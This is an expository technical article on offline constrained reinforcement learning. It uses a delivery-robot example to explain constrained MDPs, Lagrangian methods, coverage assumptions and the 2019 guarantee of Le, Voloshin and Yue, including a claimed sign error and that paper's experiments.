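# Guarantees on expected constraint cost in offline constrained reinforcement learning

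## Constrained decision problems and learning from logged data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner chooses a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, actions also carry costs, and the learner must find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average total cost stays below a threshold that the designer sets. In the offline version, the learner cannot try out actions and has only a fixed set of records of what earlier policies did. This setting suits work where experiments are expensive or dangerous, and Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give robotics and healthcare as examples.

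Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems about how far the true average cost of a learned policy can exceed the threshold. The theorems share a few definitions, which the example of a delivery robot illustrates.

The robot starts each job at a fork in a corridor. One route is a shortcut past an open stairwell straight to the recipient's door, and the other is a hallway that reaches the same door one step later. At the door, the robot hands over the parcel, earns a reward of 1, and the job ends. Passing the stairwell incurs a cost of 1. All other rewards and costs are zero.

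### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes such a problem with a set of states (fork, hallway, door, job finished), a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on how the robot got there. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost function C(s, a) and a threshold τ.

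Most of the theorems use discounted totals. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies whatever happens at step t by γ^t, so later events count for less and infinite sums stay finite. The expected reward and the expected constraint cost of a policy π are

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ] and J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ],

where both sums run over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ τ. With several costs there are several thresholds, one for each.

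With γ = 0.9, a robot that always uses the shortcut delivers the parcel at step 1, so J_R = 0.9 and J_C = 1. One that always uses the hallway delivers it at step 2, so J_R = 0.81 and J_C = 0. If the designer will tolerate one pass by the stairwell in every five jobs, then τ = 0.2. A robot that takes the shortcut with probability p has J_R = 0.81 + 0.09p and J_C = p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.2, which gives J_R = 0.828.

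The E in these formulas averages over where each job starts, chance in the environment, and the policy's own random choices, with the policy held fixed. The starting point matters more here than in an unconstrained problem, where a single deterministic policy is best from every state (Chen and Jiang, 2019, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*). In the constrained problem, the best policy can depend on the mix of starting states. The value of loosening the limit can also depend on that mix, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes it as a function of the mix. If half the robot's jobs began in the hallway, where there is nothing to decide, the same τ = 0.2 would allow the shortcut on 40 per cent of the others. If all the jobs then started at the fork again, that policy's expected cost would be twice the limit.

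Hong and colleagues keep rewards and costs between 0 and 1, leave the totals unnormalised and cap costs. Other conventions can be converted to this one. For example, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, multiply every total by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and require auxiliary rewards to reach at least τ. Setting the auxiliary reward to 1 − C turns their requirement into a cap on cost. An error of ε in their units is ε/(1 − γ) in unnormalised units, which is ten times larger at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99.

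### A linear program over visit frequencies

J_R and J_C depend on the policy in a complicated way, because a different action now leads to different states later. The occupancy measure gets rid of the complication. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

J_C(π) is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its cost, divided by 1 − γ. The robot that takes the shortcut one time in five has an occupancy of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on the pair (fork, shortcut), and 0.02/0.1 gives back J_C = 0.2.

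Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. What a policy spends in a state must equal what starts there plus what flows in:

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

with d_0 the distribution of starting states. At the door the right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.072) = 0.0828, the two terms being arrivals from the shortcut and from the hallway, and 0.0828/0.1 is the J_R of 0.828 found above.

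The objective, the flow equations and the cost limit are all linear in d, so the problem is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. Altman established this result, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy. The survey works through the example of a factory that maximises profit under a carbon budget, with 18 states and 8 actions, giving 144 unknowns. The optimal policy randomises between dirty and clean energy in exactly one state.

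The cost limit makes the coin necessary. Without one, a linear program of this kind always has a deterministic policy among its optima, because deterministic policies sit at the corners of the set of occupancy measures. A cost limit cuts through the set and creates new corners partway along its edges, where two deterministic policies mix. With K constraints, the optimum needs a mix of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. The delivery robot has one constraint and mixes two policies, because the shortcut alone breaks the limit and the hallway alone earns less reward than the limit allows. For the same reason, the usual method of backward induction, which fixes the best action in the last step and works towards the first, no longer finds the optimum, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out.

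A solver needs the transition rule P, though, and an offline learner has only samples from it.

### The price of a constraint

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective by charging for it:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) + λ(τ − J_C(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

L subtracts the multiplier λ from a policy's expected return for each unit of expected cost above τ, and adds λ for each unit below τ. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward R − λC, which is why so many algorithms use this approach.

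A saddle point is a pair (π*, λ*) in which π* maximises L given λ*, and λ* minimises L given π*. Under a condition discussed shortly, the π* of a saddle point solves the constrained problem. For the robot, λ* = 0.09, which makes L equal to 0.828 for both the shortcut (0.9 + 0.09 × (0.2 − 1)) and the hallway (0.81 + 0.09 × 0.2). λ* is also the rate at which the best attainable reward rises with the limit τ, so raising τ from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.009. In Rawat's factory, λ* is 1.20 units of profit per extra ton of permitted carbon.

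At λ* the two routes are equally good, so the multiplier alone does not determine how often to take each. The best response is always the shortcut when λ is slightly below 0.09 and always the hallway when it is slightly above. A primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, can therefore keep switching between the routes, although its average over iterations settles. Hong and colleagues' method returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies produced by the iterations at random and follows it for the whole episode. The threshold then holds for the mixture but not necessarily for each policy in it. In the robot example, one draw in five gives a policy with J_C = 1, five times the limit.

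The condition that makes all this work is Slater's: some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Always taking the hallway leaves a slack of 0.2. Hong and colleagues regard the assumption as mild, since loosening the threshold a little will secure it whenever the problem is feasible at all. Slack also bounds the price. Call the policy with room to spare π_s. No policy beats π* at the price λ*, so

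J_R(π_s) + λ*(τ − J_C(π_s)) ≤ J_R(π*),

and λ* is at most (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_s)) divided by the slack. For the robot that is 0.018/0.2 = 0.09, which happens to be exact. A learner that does not know the optimal reward can only say that the numerator is no more than 1/(1 − γ). Hong and colleagues write the slack as φ/(1 − γ), which gives λ* ≤ 1/φ, and Ko and colleagues state the same bound for the sum of the multipliers when there are several constraints. The robot has φ = 0.02, so the general bound is 50, more than five hundred times the true price.

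The bound on λ* matters because algorithms search for the Lagrange multiplier in a range from 0 to B, and B determines how far an approximate solution can exceed the cost threshold. Suppose an algorithm stops at a near saddle point with error ξ, and its policy π̂ exceeds the threshold by v. The policy must come within ξ of the optimum even when the multiplier is B, so J_R(π̂) − Bv ≥ J_R(π*) − ξ. Exceeding the threshold by v can add at most λ*v to the reward, so J_R(π̂) ≤ J_R(π*) + λ*v. Together, these inequalities give v ≤ ξ/(B − λ*) if B > λ*, but no limit on v otherwise. Hong and colleagues set B = 1 + 1/φ, which keeps the violation at or below ξ.

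### What the log covers

Each record in the logged data contains a state, an action and the next state, and often the reward and cost. The behaviour policy is whatever policy produced these records. Most theorems treat the records as independent draws from a data distribution μ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes this as a standard simplification, since steps from the same episode depend on one another.

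Suppose the robot's log comes from a cautious controller that took the shortcut in one job out of a hundred. A thousand jobs then contain about ten passes by the stairwell, and the learner has no other data on the stairwell. The candidate policy takes the shortcut twenty times as often. This mismatch between where the data lie and where the new policy goes is called distribution shift.

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's reward or cost from data collected by another. The most direct method weights each episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This estimate is unbiased, but the ratios multiply from step to step. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions, where the logging policy chose each action with equal probability and the new policy always picks the first. A 20-step episode that contains only the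 first action gets a weight of 2^20, about a million, even though a moderate amount of logged data is clearly enough to evaluate either action.

Comparing state-action visits rather than whole episodes avoids the explosion. A policy's density ratio at each state-action pair is its occupancy measure divided by the data distribution.

| State and action | Best permitted policy | Logged data | Density ratio |
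|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, shortcut | 0.020 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Fork, hallway | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.81 |
| Hallway, drive on | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.81 |
| Door, hand over | 0.083 | 0.081 | 1.02 |
| Job finished | 0.745 | 0.730 | 1.02 |

A concentrability coefficient condenses such a column into one number, usually its largest entry, here 20. The value depends heavily on the definition. Full coverage requires a bound that holds for every candidate policy, and the policy that always takes the shortcut raises the coefficient to 100. Chen and Jiang use a version, which they credit to Munos in 2003, that treats each time step separately without discounting. At step 0, the same policy puts all its weight on a pair with 0.001 of the data, so the coefficient is 1,000. Hong and colleagues use the root mean square of the ratio over the data. For the best permitted policy, the mean square is about 1.4 because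 the large ratio applies to few records.

Partial coverage requires a bounded density ratio for only one good policy. If the building also had a goods lift that no robot in the log ever used, any policy that took the lift would have an infinite density ratio. Full coverage would then fail, but the policy in the table would still have a ratio of 20. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) objects to full coverage for this reason, arguing that policies that are neither good nor present in the data can make the coefficient exponentially large, even where a good policy is easy to find. Partial coverage still has to be assumed, because the learner cannot compute the occupancy of an optimal policy it has not found. Ko and colleagues assume that the learner knows an upper bound on the coefficient in advance.

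### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Real problems have too many states to estimate a value for each one separately. The learner instead searches a function class F, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, for a policy's Q-function. The Q-function gives the expected total reward (or cost) of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

Realizability means that F contains the true Q-functions. The robot's Q-function for reward is 0.9 at (fork, shortcut), 0.81 at (fork, hallway), 0.9 in the hallway, 1 at the door and 0 once the job is finished. It is the same for every policy because the robot only has a choice at the first step. Any class that contains this function satisfies realizability for the reward.

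That would be enough in ordinary supervised learning, but it often isn't here, because the data contain no labels for long-run totals. The learner has to construct labels from the value equation, which sets the value of a state-action pair equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. Fitted Q evaluation, which underlies the 2019 guarantee, regresses on labels of the form r + γf(s′, π), where f is the previous estimate. If no function in F matches the labels that f generates, that round of regression has an error that more data can't remove. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that applying the value equation once to any function in F, for any candidate policy, gives a function in F.

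A class that holds only the robot's true Q-function is complete, since the value equation returns that function unchanged. Suppose the class also contains the function that is zero everywhere. Applying the equation to zero gives the reward function, which is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. The reward function is not in the class, so completeness fails while realizability still holds. Adding the results of applying the equation to zero once and twice restores completeness. Enlarging a class can never harm realizability but can destroy completeness, so a bigger network, the obvious remedy for a poor model, is not guaranteed to help here. Hong and colleagues call completeness a strong assumption that is hard to meet, but it is also hard to do without. Chen and Jiang conjectured that full coverage and realizable value functions are not sufficient for learning from a reasonable amount of data,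 and Foster and colleagues later proved it.

### Pessimism

Maximising over noisy estimates tends to select those that are too optimistic. If the robots in the log had used the goods lift only twice, both times without mishap, its average recorded cost would be 0, and a learner that used only averages might send every parcel by lift. Pessimism corrects for this by adding a penalty to each estimated cost and subtracting one from each estimated reward. The penalty is larger where there are fewer data, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 0.71 for two lift trips and 0.05 for four hundred.

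Pessimism allows a weaker coverage assumption. Pessimistic value iteration, a method from Jin and colleagues that Rawat describes, has an error bound that depends on the number of records along the optimal policy's path, not on records elsewhere. Gaps elsewhere in the data make other policies look worse than they are, which does little harm when the aim is to find one good policy.

### The form of the guarantee

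With these pieces in place, most of the theorems fit one template. Given n records, and under stated assumptions on coverage and on the function class, the learned policy π̂ satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

J_C(π̂) ≤ τ + ε and J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) − ε,

where π* is the best policy that meets the threshold. The main theorem of Hong and colleagues has this form, up to constants in front of ε.

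The probability 1 − δ is taken over the random draw of the log. With τ = 0.2 and ε and δ both 0.05, if we collected many fresh logs from the same cautious controller and learned a policy from each, at least 95 per cent of those policies would, on average, pass the stairwell in no more than a quarter of their jobs. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining logs, and the learner cannot detect whether it has one of them. The expectation inside J_C is taken over the jobs the robot does after a particular π̂ is deployed, so it does not limit what happens in any single job.

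How much data the template needs varies from theorem to theorem, but the unconstrained result of Chen and Jiang gives the general pattern. To come within ε of the best policy, as a fraction of the largest possible total, their version of fitted Q-learning needs

n = O( C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) )

records, where C is their concentrability coefficient and |F| the number of functions in the class. Confidence is cheap in this formula. With a million functions, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the requirement by about 27 per cent. Cutting ε by the same factor of a hundred multiplies it by ten thousand.

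## 2019: the first guarantee on constraint cost from logged data

Chen and Jiang's formula applies to a learner with a single objective. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proved a similar result for a learner that must also keep its costs under set limits. They knew of no earlier work on that problem with a fixed dataset. Their method splits the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning from logged data and repeated adjustment of the weight on each cost.

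### The game between policy and prices

The approach follows a 2018 method by Agarwal and colleagues for training classifiers under fairness limits. Two players share the Lagrangian L(π, λ). One chooses a policy to make it large, the other chooses prices to make it small, and a saddle point is an equilibrium of their game. (Le and colleagues write everything with the signs reversed, as a main cost to minimise, which changes nothing of substance.)

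One can easily check a classifier's fairness by running the classifier on the training data and counting the outcomes. Checking a new policy's cost from logged data requires off-policy evaluation, for which Le and colleagues proposed a new estimator, fitted Q evaluation. Each round t of their algorithm has five steps.

1. **Learn a policy.** Fitted Q iteration looks for the best policy under the priced reward R − λC. It starts from an arbitrary function Q_0 and repeats one regression K times. In the k-th regression, each record gets the label y = r − λc + γ max_a Q_{k−1}(s′, a), and Q_k is the function in the class F with the smallest squared error on those labels. The policy π_t takes the action with the highest Q_K in every state.
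2. **Evaluate it.** Fitted Q evaluation estimates J_R(π_t) and J_C(π_t) separately. The regressions are the same except that the label uses the action π_t would take next instead of the best action. For the constraint cost it is y = c + γ Q_{k−1}(s′, π_t(s′)).
3. **Average.** The mixture policy π̂ gives π_1, …, π_t equal weight, so its estimated reward and cost are the averages of theirs. The algorithm also averages the prices, giving λ̂.
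4. **Test for stopping.** The duality gap is the largest value of L(π, λ̂) over policies minus the smallest value of L(π̂, λ) over prices. One more run of steps 1 and 2, at the price λ̂, estimates the first quantity. For the second, the whole price budget B goes on the most violated constraint, or on none if π̂ meets every limit. When the gap is at most ω, the algorithm returns π̂.
5. **Update the prices.** The exponentiated-gradient rule multiplies each price by e^{ηz}, where z is the estimated cost of π_t minus the threshold and η is a step size. It then rescales the prices so that they add up to B. A dummy constraint whose z is always zero absorbs the part of B that the real constraints do not need.

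### Two rounds by hand

For the delivery robot, we set τ = 0.2, B = 0.2, η = 2 and ω = 0.01, and assume the log is large enough for every regression to be exact. The algorithm starts by splitting B evenly, so the stairwell constraint and the dummy constraint each have a Lagrange multiplier of 0.1.

In round 1, fitted Q iteration starts from zero. After one regression, the shortcut is worth −0.1, its penalty, and the hallway is worth 0. After two, the reward at the door has propagated to the shortcut, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, but not to the hallway, which is still worth 0. After three, the hallway is worth 0.81, more than the shortcut. Stopping at K = 2 would have produced the wrong policy.

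Fitted Q evaluation then returns J_R = 0.81 and J_C = 0. At the average multiplier of 0.1, the best response has a value of 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The least favourable multiplier for a robot that never passes the stairwell is zero, which gives 0.81. The gap is 0.02, so the algorithm continues. With z = 0 − 0.2, the stairwell's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × e^{−0.4} = 0.067, and rescaling gives a new multiplier of 0.2 × 0.067/(0.067 + 0.1) = 0.080.

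In round 2, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.080 = 0.820, which beats the hallway's 0.81. The shortcut has a cost of 1, and adding it to the mixture gives J_R = 0.855 and J_C = 0.5. The average multiplier is 0.0901, and the best response to it is worth 0.828. The least favourable multiplier for the mixture is the maximum, 0.2, which gives 0.855 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.795. The gap between these two values has grown to 0.033. With z = 0.8, the multiplier rises to 0.154, and the algorithm chooses the hallway in each of the next three rounds.

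| Round | Price | Policy learned | J_R of mixture | J_C of mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Hallway | 0.810 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.080 | Shortcut | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.154 | Hallway | 0.840 | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.138 | Hallway | 0.833 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.120 | Hallway | 0.828 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

The algorithm stops after round 5 and returns the best permitted policy, which has a one-in-five chance of taking the shortcut. Le and colleagues mention that a user who dislikes the randomness can instead pick the best single policy according to the algorithm's estimates. For this robot, that means always taking the hallway and giving up 0.018 of reward.

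### A sign error in the printed update

The update in step 5 differs from the one Le and colleagues print, which uses e^{−ηz} and so lowers a constraint's multiplier when the policy violates that constraint. The gradient-descent variant in their appendix has the same minus sign. The printed rule also appears unchanged in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and in the thesis that reprints the work, *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning* (Le, 2020).

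The proof shows that the plus sign is correct. It relies on a regret inequality, which requires the chosen multipliers to penalise the policies, over all rounds, almost as heavily as the best fixed multipliers would have in hindsight. The plus sign achieves this by raising the multiplier on a violated constraint, whereas the printed minus sign lowers it. With the minus sign and B = 0.15, the robot's first multiplier would be 0.075, low enough to make the shortcut the best choice. The next would be 0.025, and the robot would take the shortcut in every round from then on, at five times the permitted cost. The gap would never close, so the algorithm would not meet its stopping rule. The experiments did converge to policies within their limits, so the code presumably used the plus sign.

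### How many rounds the game needs

With the sign corrected, Theorem 4.1 bounds the gap after T rounds with m constraints:

gap ≤ 2B ln(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ²,

where Ḡ is the largest possible constraint cost. The first term is the price of starting without any information about λ, and it fades as rounds accumulate. The second comes from the size of the steps and does not fade. Choosing η = ω/(4Ḡ²B) balances the two and brings the gap down to ω within

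T = 16B²Ḡ² ln(m + 1)/ω²

rounds. The argument combines two facts. The prices have low regret, and each π_t is a best response to the prices of its round, so the averages of both sequences lie close to an equilibrium. Exponentiated gradient has a regret that grows with √(T ln m), whereas ordinary gradient descent has √(Tm), which is why extra constraints add so little here.

For the robot, the formula gives about 4,400 rounds at a step size of 0.0125, while the hand calculation needed five rounds at a step size of 2. The formula is more conservative because the theorem must hold even for the worst sequence of policies, and this example is an easy one.

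All of this concerns the estimated gap, and a small estimated gap means little unless the estimates of J_R and J_C are close to their true values. The proof also assumes that each learned policy is an exact best response under the estimated Lagrangian, but fitted Q iteration only approximates one.

### The error of fitted Q evaluation

Theorem 4.2 deals with the estimates. For a policy π whose total cost cannot exceed C̄, the estimate after K regressions satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

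|estimate − truth| ≤ γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} × [ √β (2d + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} C̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2} ].

Here ε is the statistical error of one regression, measured as a root mean square over the logged data. The number d measures how far F is from Bellman completeness, as the largest distance from F to any label function that a member of F can generate. More data reduces ε but does not change d.

β is the concentrability coefficient. Le and colleagues define β(t) as the largest density ratio that any sequence of t policies can produce after t steps, and β as a weighted average of these ratios over t. It enters because the regressions control the error where the log has records, while the estimate depends on the error where π goes. If π visits a pair a hundred times as often as the log does, the squared error there can count a hundred times as much, hence the square root.

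The factor in front describes how errors accumulate as each regression builds on the one before. It equals 30 at γ = 0.9 and is close to 1,000 at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 and β = 100, a regression error of 0.001 can become an error of 0.3 in the estimated cost, which is more than the robot's allowance.

The last term is the remaining effect of the arbitrary starting function. At γ = 0.9, its full contribution is about C̄ after 100 regressions and about 0.005C̄ after 200. Reducing it takes more computing time but almost no extra data.

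To reach a given ε, the theorem requires

n = O( (C̄⁴/ε²) × [ ln(K/δ) + dim_F ln(C̄²/ε²) + ln dim_F ] )

records. Here dim_F is the pseudo-dimension of F, a measure of its flexibility that can be finite even when F has infinitely many members. For a neural network with piecewise linear units it grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. Earlier analyses of related algorithms needed a number of records proportional to 1/ε⁴, and Le and colleagues presented the improvement to 1/ε² as a contribution in its own right. They prove a matching theorem for fitted Q iteration, with the larger factor 2γ/(1 − γ)³ in front.

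### The bound on the final policy

Theorem 4.4 puts the pieces together. It assumes Bellman completeness, so that d = 0, an assumption that researchers later removed. It also assumes that β is finite. Corrected in one place, its bound on each constraint reads

J_C(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B + γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} × [ √β ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2} ],

where C̄ now bounds the main objective and V̄ = C̄ + BḠ bounds the priced total that fitted Q iteration has to learn. The required number of records is the same as before, with V̄ in place of C̄ and K(m + 1) in place of K.

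The correction is to the term 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which Le and colleagues print as 2(V̄ + ω)/B in both the preprint and the ICML version. The printed term equals 2Ḡ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B, so it never falls below 2Ḡ, however large B becomes. No policy can have a constraint cost above Ḡ, so the printed inequality is true of every policy. Their remark that a large enough B makes the constraints hold approximately therefore does not follow from it.

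The smaller term is in the appendix, where Lemma C.2 proves it. The last step of the main proof then replaces C̄ by the larger V̄, which is valid but throws the result away. The reasoning behind the lemma is short. Suppose the mixture exceeds a threshold by v according to the estimates. Putting the whole budget on that constraint brings the Lagrangian down to J_R(π̂) − Bv. Any policy π_f that meets the limits has a Lagrangian of at least J_R(π_f), whatever the prices. The stopping rule keeps these two values within ω of each other, so

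v ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π_f) + ω)/B.

Two rewards can differ by at most 2C̄, so the lemma holds, and its bound is slightly loose. The policy π_f must meet the limits under both the estimated and the true values, so it needs some slack. If fitted Q iteration falls short of the true best response in the stopping test, v increases by the shortfall divided by B.

Each part of the bound now has a separate origin.

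| Part of the bound | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2(C̄ + ω)/B | Prices cannot rise above B, so a violation can pay for itself | A larger B |
| √β ε | Regression error, magnified where the policy leaves the data | More records, better coverage |
| 2γ^{K/2} V̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2} | The arbitrary starting function | More regressions |

Raising B is expensive. To bring the first part down to 0.05 for the robot, with C̄ = Ḡ = 1, B must be about 40. V̄ is then 41 and enters the data requirement to the fourth power, so doubling B again would multiply the records needed by almost sixteen and the rounds by four. The guarantee on reward suffers too:

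J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) − ω − (4 + B) γ/(1 − γ)³ × [ √β ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄ ].

B appears there because an error in an estimated cost, once multiplied by its price, becomes an error in the Lagrangian.

Le and colleagues assume Slater's condition but do not use the size of the slack, which would give a much tighter bound on the violation. The slack limits the equilibrium multiplier λ*, and the inequality v ≤ ξ/(B − λ*) then applies with ξ = ω. For the robot at B = 0.2, this gives a violation of at most 0.09, compared with 10 from the lemma. The tighter bound also shrinks with ω while B stays fixed.

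The theorem's constants are too large for the bound to be used literally. The appendix gives the leading factor as 24 × 214 × V̄⁴/ε². With B = 40, γ = 0.9, β = 100 and a target of 0.05 for the regression part, a robot that makes a single decision would need more than 10^17 records, before counting the logarithmic terms. The stated confidence is also slightly too high, because the proof treats the target of each regression as fixed, although it was computed from the same records, and does not divide δ among the T rounds. Standard arguments can fix both problems with a larger complexity term, without changing the form of the result. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the violation tends to zero as B, K and n grow, provided β is finite and the function class is complete.

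### No pessimism, so full coverage

None of the five steps penalises actions that have little data, so fitted Q iteration tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates. Fitted Q evaluation then evaluates the resulting policy from the same log, which has the same gaps. If it underestimates a cost, the weight on that constraint falls, and the next policy is penalised even less for incurring that cost.

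Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) found this to be a practical problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, presented at the same conference. Standard deep algorithms such as DQN failed to learn from a fixed dataset that did not resemble the behaviour of the policy they were learning, and the paper traced the failure to extrapolation errors.

Le and colleagues exclude the problem by assumption. Their coefficient must cover every sequence of policies because of how errors propagate in fitted Q iteration. Each Q_k has its own greedy policy. The error of the final policy is a sum over the errors of all K regressions, and the error of an early regression propagates through the greedy policies of the later ones. Those policies depend on the data and the Lagrange multipliers, so they aren't known in advance, and the proof takes the worst case over all sequences. Evaluating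 one known policy would require a much weaker assumption, and Le and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that theirs is stronger than fitted Q evaluation requires.

The paper calls the assumption valid for a fairly large class of problems and states that β is finite whenever there are finitely many states and actions, but by its own definition β is infinite if some policy can reach a state-action pair that the data distribution misses. This happens in the building with an unused goods lift, which has only a handful of states, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. The algorithm would still run and return a policy, since no step computes β. The definition also has a smaller error. It averages over steps from t = 1, but the proof also needs step 0, where the robot makes its only choice.

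Even when β is finite, the amount of data needed can be impractically large. In the combination lock, an example that the appendix takes from Koenig and Simmons, the states form a chain. One action advances by one state, the other returns to the start, and only the last state carries a reward. If the behaviour policy picks each action half the time and the chain has 21 states, about one attempt in a million reaches the end without a reset. The number of episodes needed to learn or evaluate the policy that always advances grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

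β is at most LM if no policy can make any state more than L times as frequent as it is in the log, and the behaviour policy gives every action a probability above 1/M in every state. Data from a heavily randomised controller can satisfy the second condition, which fails for data from a competent operator who avoids certain actions.

### FrozenLake

The first experiment comes close to that ideal. FrozenLake is an 8 × 8 grid with a start, a goal and several holes, and an episode ends at the goal or in a hole. The behaviour policy chose a random move 95 per cent of the time and otherwise followed a trained network, so each of the four moves had a probability of at least 0.24 everywhere. Le and colleagues recorded 5,000 trajectories. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and stepping into a hole incurred a cost of 1. They set the cost limit τ to 0.1, which they interpreted as an acceptable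 probability of failure. This limit was about three quarters of the behaviour policy's cost.

The estimated gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero. In test runs, the learned mixture's constraint cost stayed below the threshold throughout, and its reward rose to match that of DQN, which had learned by interacting with the environment without any constraint. The mixture beat the behaviour policy on both reward and constraint cost.

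This is an easy test of a constraint, since an episode that ends at the goal cannot have ended in a hole and the two aims barely conflict. Le and colleagues take the fast convergence as support for their theory, but their settings fall far outside the useful range of Theorem 4.1. They used B = 30 and η = 50, which makes the second term of the bound 3,000 in a problem where no total exceeds 1. With the step size that the theorem recommends for a gap of 0.1, the algorithm would need about a million rounds. Even with perfect estimates, Lemma C.2 at B = 30 allows a violation of 0.067, two thirds of the threshold.

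### CarRacing

In the second experiment, the constraints do conflict with the objective. A simulated car must cover at least 95 per cent of a track. The learner sees only 96 × 96 pixel images with three colour channels and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. It receives a reward for each new section of track and a small penalty for each time step. One constraint limits the number of braking actions, as a proxy for smooth driving, and the other limits the cumulative distance from the centre of the lane. A fast driver brakes often and cuts corners, which raises both quantities.

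The data consisted of about 94,000 transitions from randomised runs of DDQN, a variant of DQN. The preprint reports about 1,500 trajectories, whereas the ICML version and Le's thesis report about 5,000. Le and colleagues set each threshold at 75 per cent of the cost of a DDQN driver trained online without constraints, so this driver exceeds both limits by construction. They used convolutional networks as the function class, with B = 10 and η = 0.01.

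The mixture exceeded the braking limit for several rounds, then met both limits with a main cost comparable to the unconstrained driver's. Nearly all the individual policies in the mixture also met both limits, which the theorem does not guarantee.

The main baseline was regularised least-squares policy iteration, an older method that learns once from a fixed weighting of reward and costs. With the cost weights obtained by solving the game, its policy drove well but did not stay within the limits. Le and colleagues then searched a grid of fixed weights, using both this method and fitted Q iteration. About 10 per cent of the resulting policies met both constraints, all of them from fitted Q iteration. Small changes in a weight led to large changes in cost, as expected when the best response switches abruptly at the equilibrium weight.

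Since the guarantee relies on fitted Q evaluation, they also tested that method separately, estimating the constraint cost of a single policy from random subsets of 10 to 100 per cent of the transitions, with 30 trials each. In FrozenLake it did about as well as doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a learned model of the environment. In CarRacing it was clearly more accurate than the other estimators, but these were at a severe disadvantage. The evaluated policy was deterministic and episodes in the data ran up to 469 steps, so importance weighting typically gave an estimate of zero, and the learned model could not predict more than a few steps ahead.

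## How an indicator cost turns an expected-cost bound into a catastrophe probability

Le and colleagues could read their FrozenLake limit of 0.1 as a probability of failure because stepping into a hole had an indicator cost, one that equals 1 when a specified event happens and 0 otherwise. The expectation of such a variable is the probability of the event. Their paper makes the point in one line, with S_error for the set of states to avoid:

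J_C(π) = E[ 1(s ∈ S_error) ] = P(s ∈ S_error) ≤ τ.

Control engineers call a limit on a probability a chance constraint. The line holds for a single state s, but elsewhere in the paper J_C is a discounted sum over a whole episode. The expectation of that sum equals the probability of a catastrophe only if the cost can occur at most once and discounting does not reduce it.

### Chance constraints before offline learning

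The paper credits the example to earlier work on planning. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) considers a vehicle that must reach its goal while keeping the probability of hitting an obstacle or leaving a permitted region below a threshold. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) considers Mars landings, for which ground operators already used such thresholds. Before a rover entered the atmosphere, the operators decided whether to correct its course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity. Both methods start from a known model of the vehicle and its disturbances, which an offline learner does not have.

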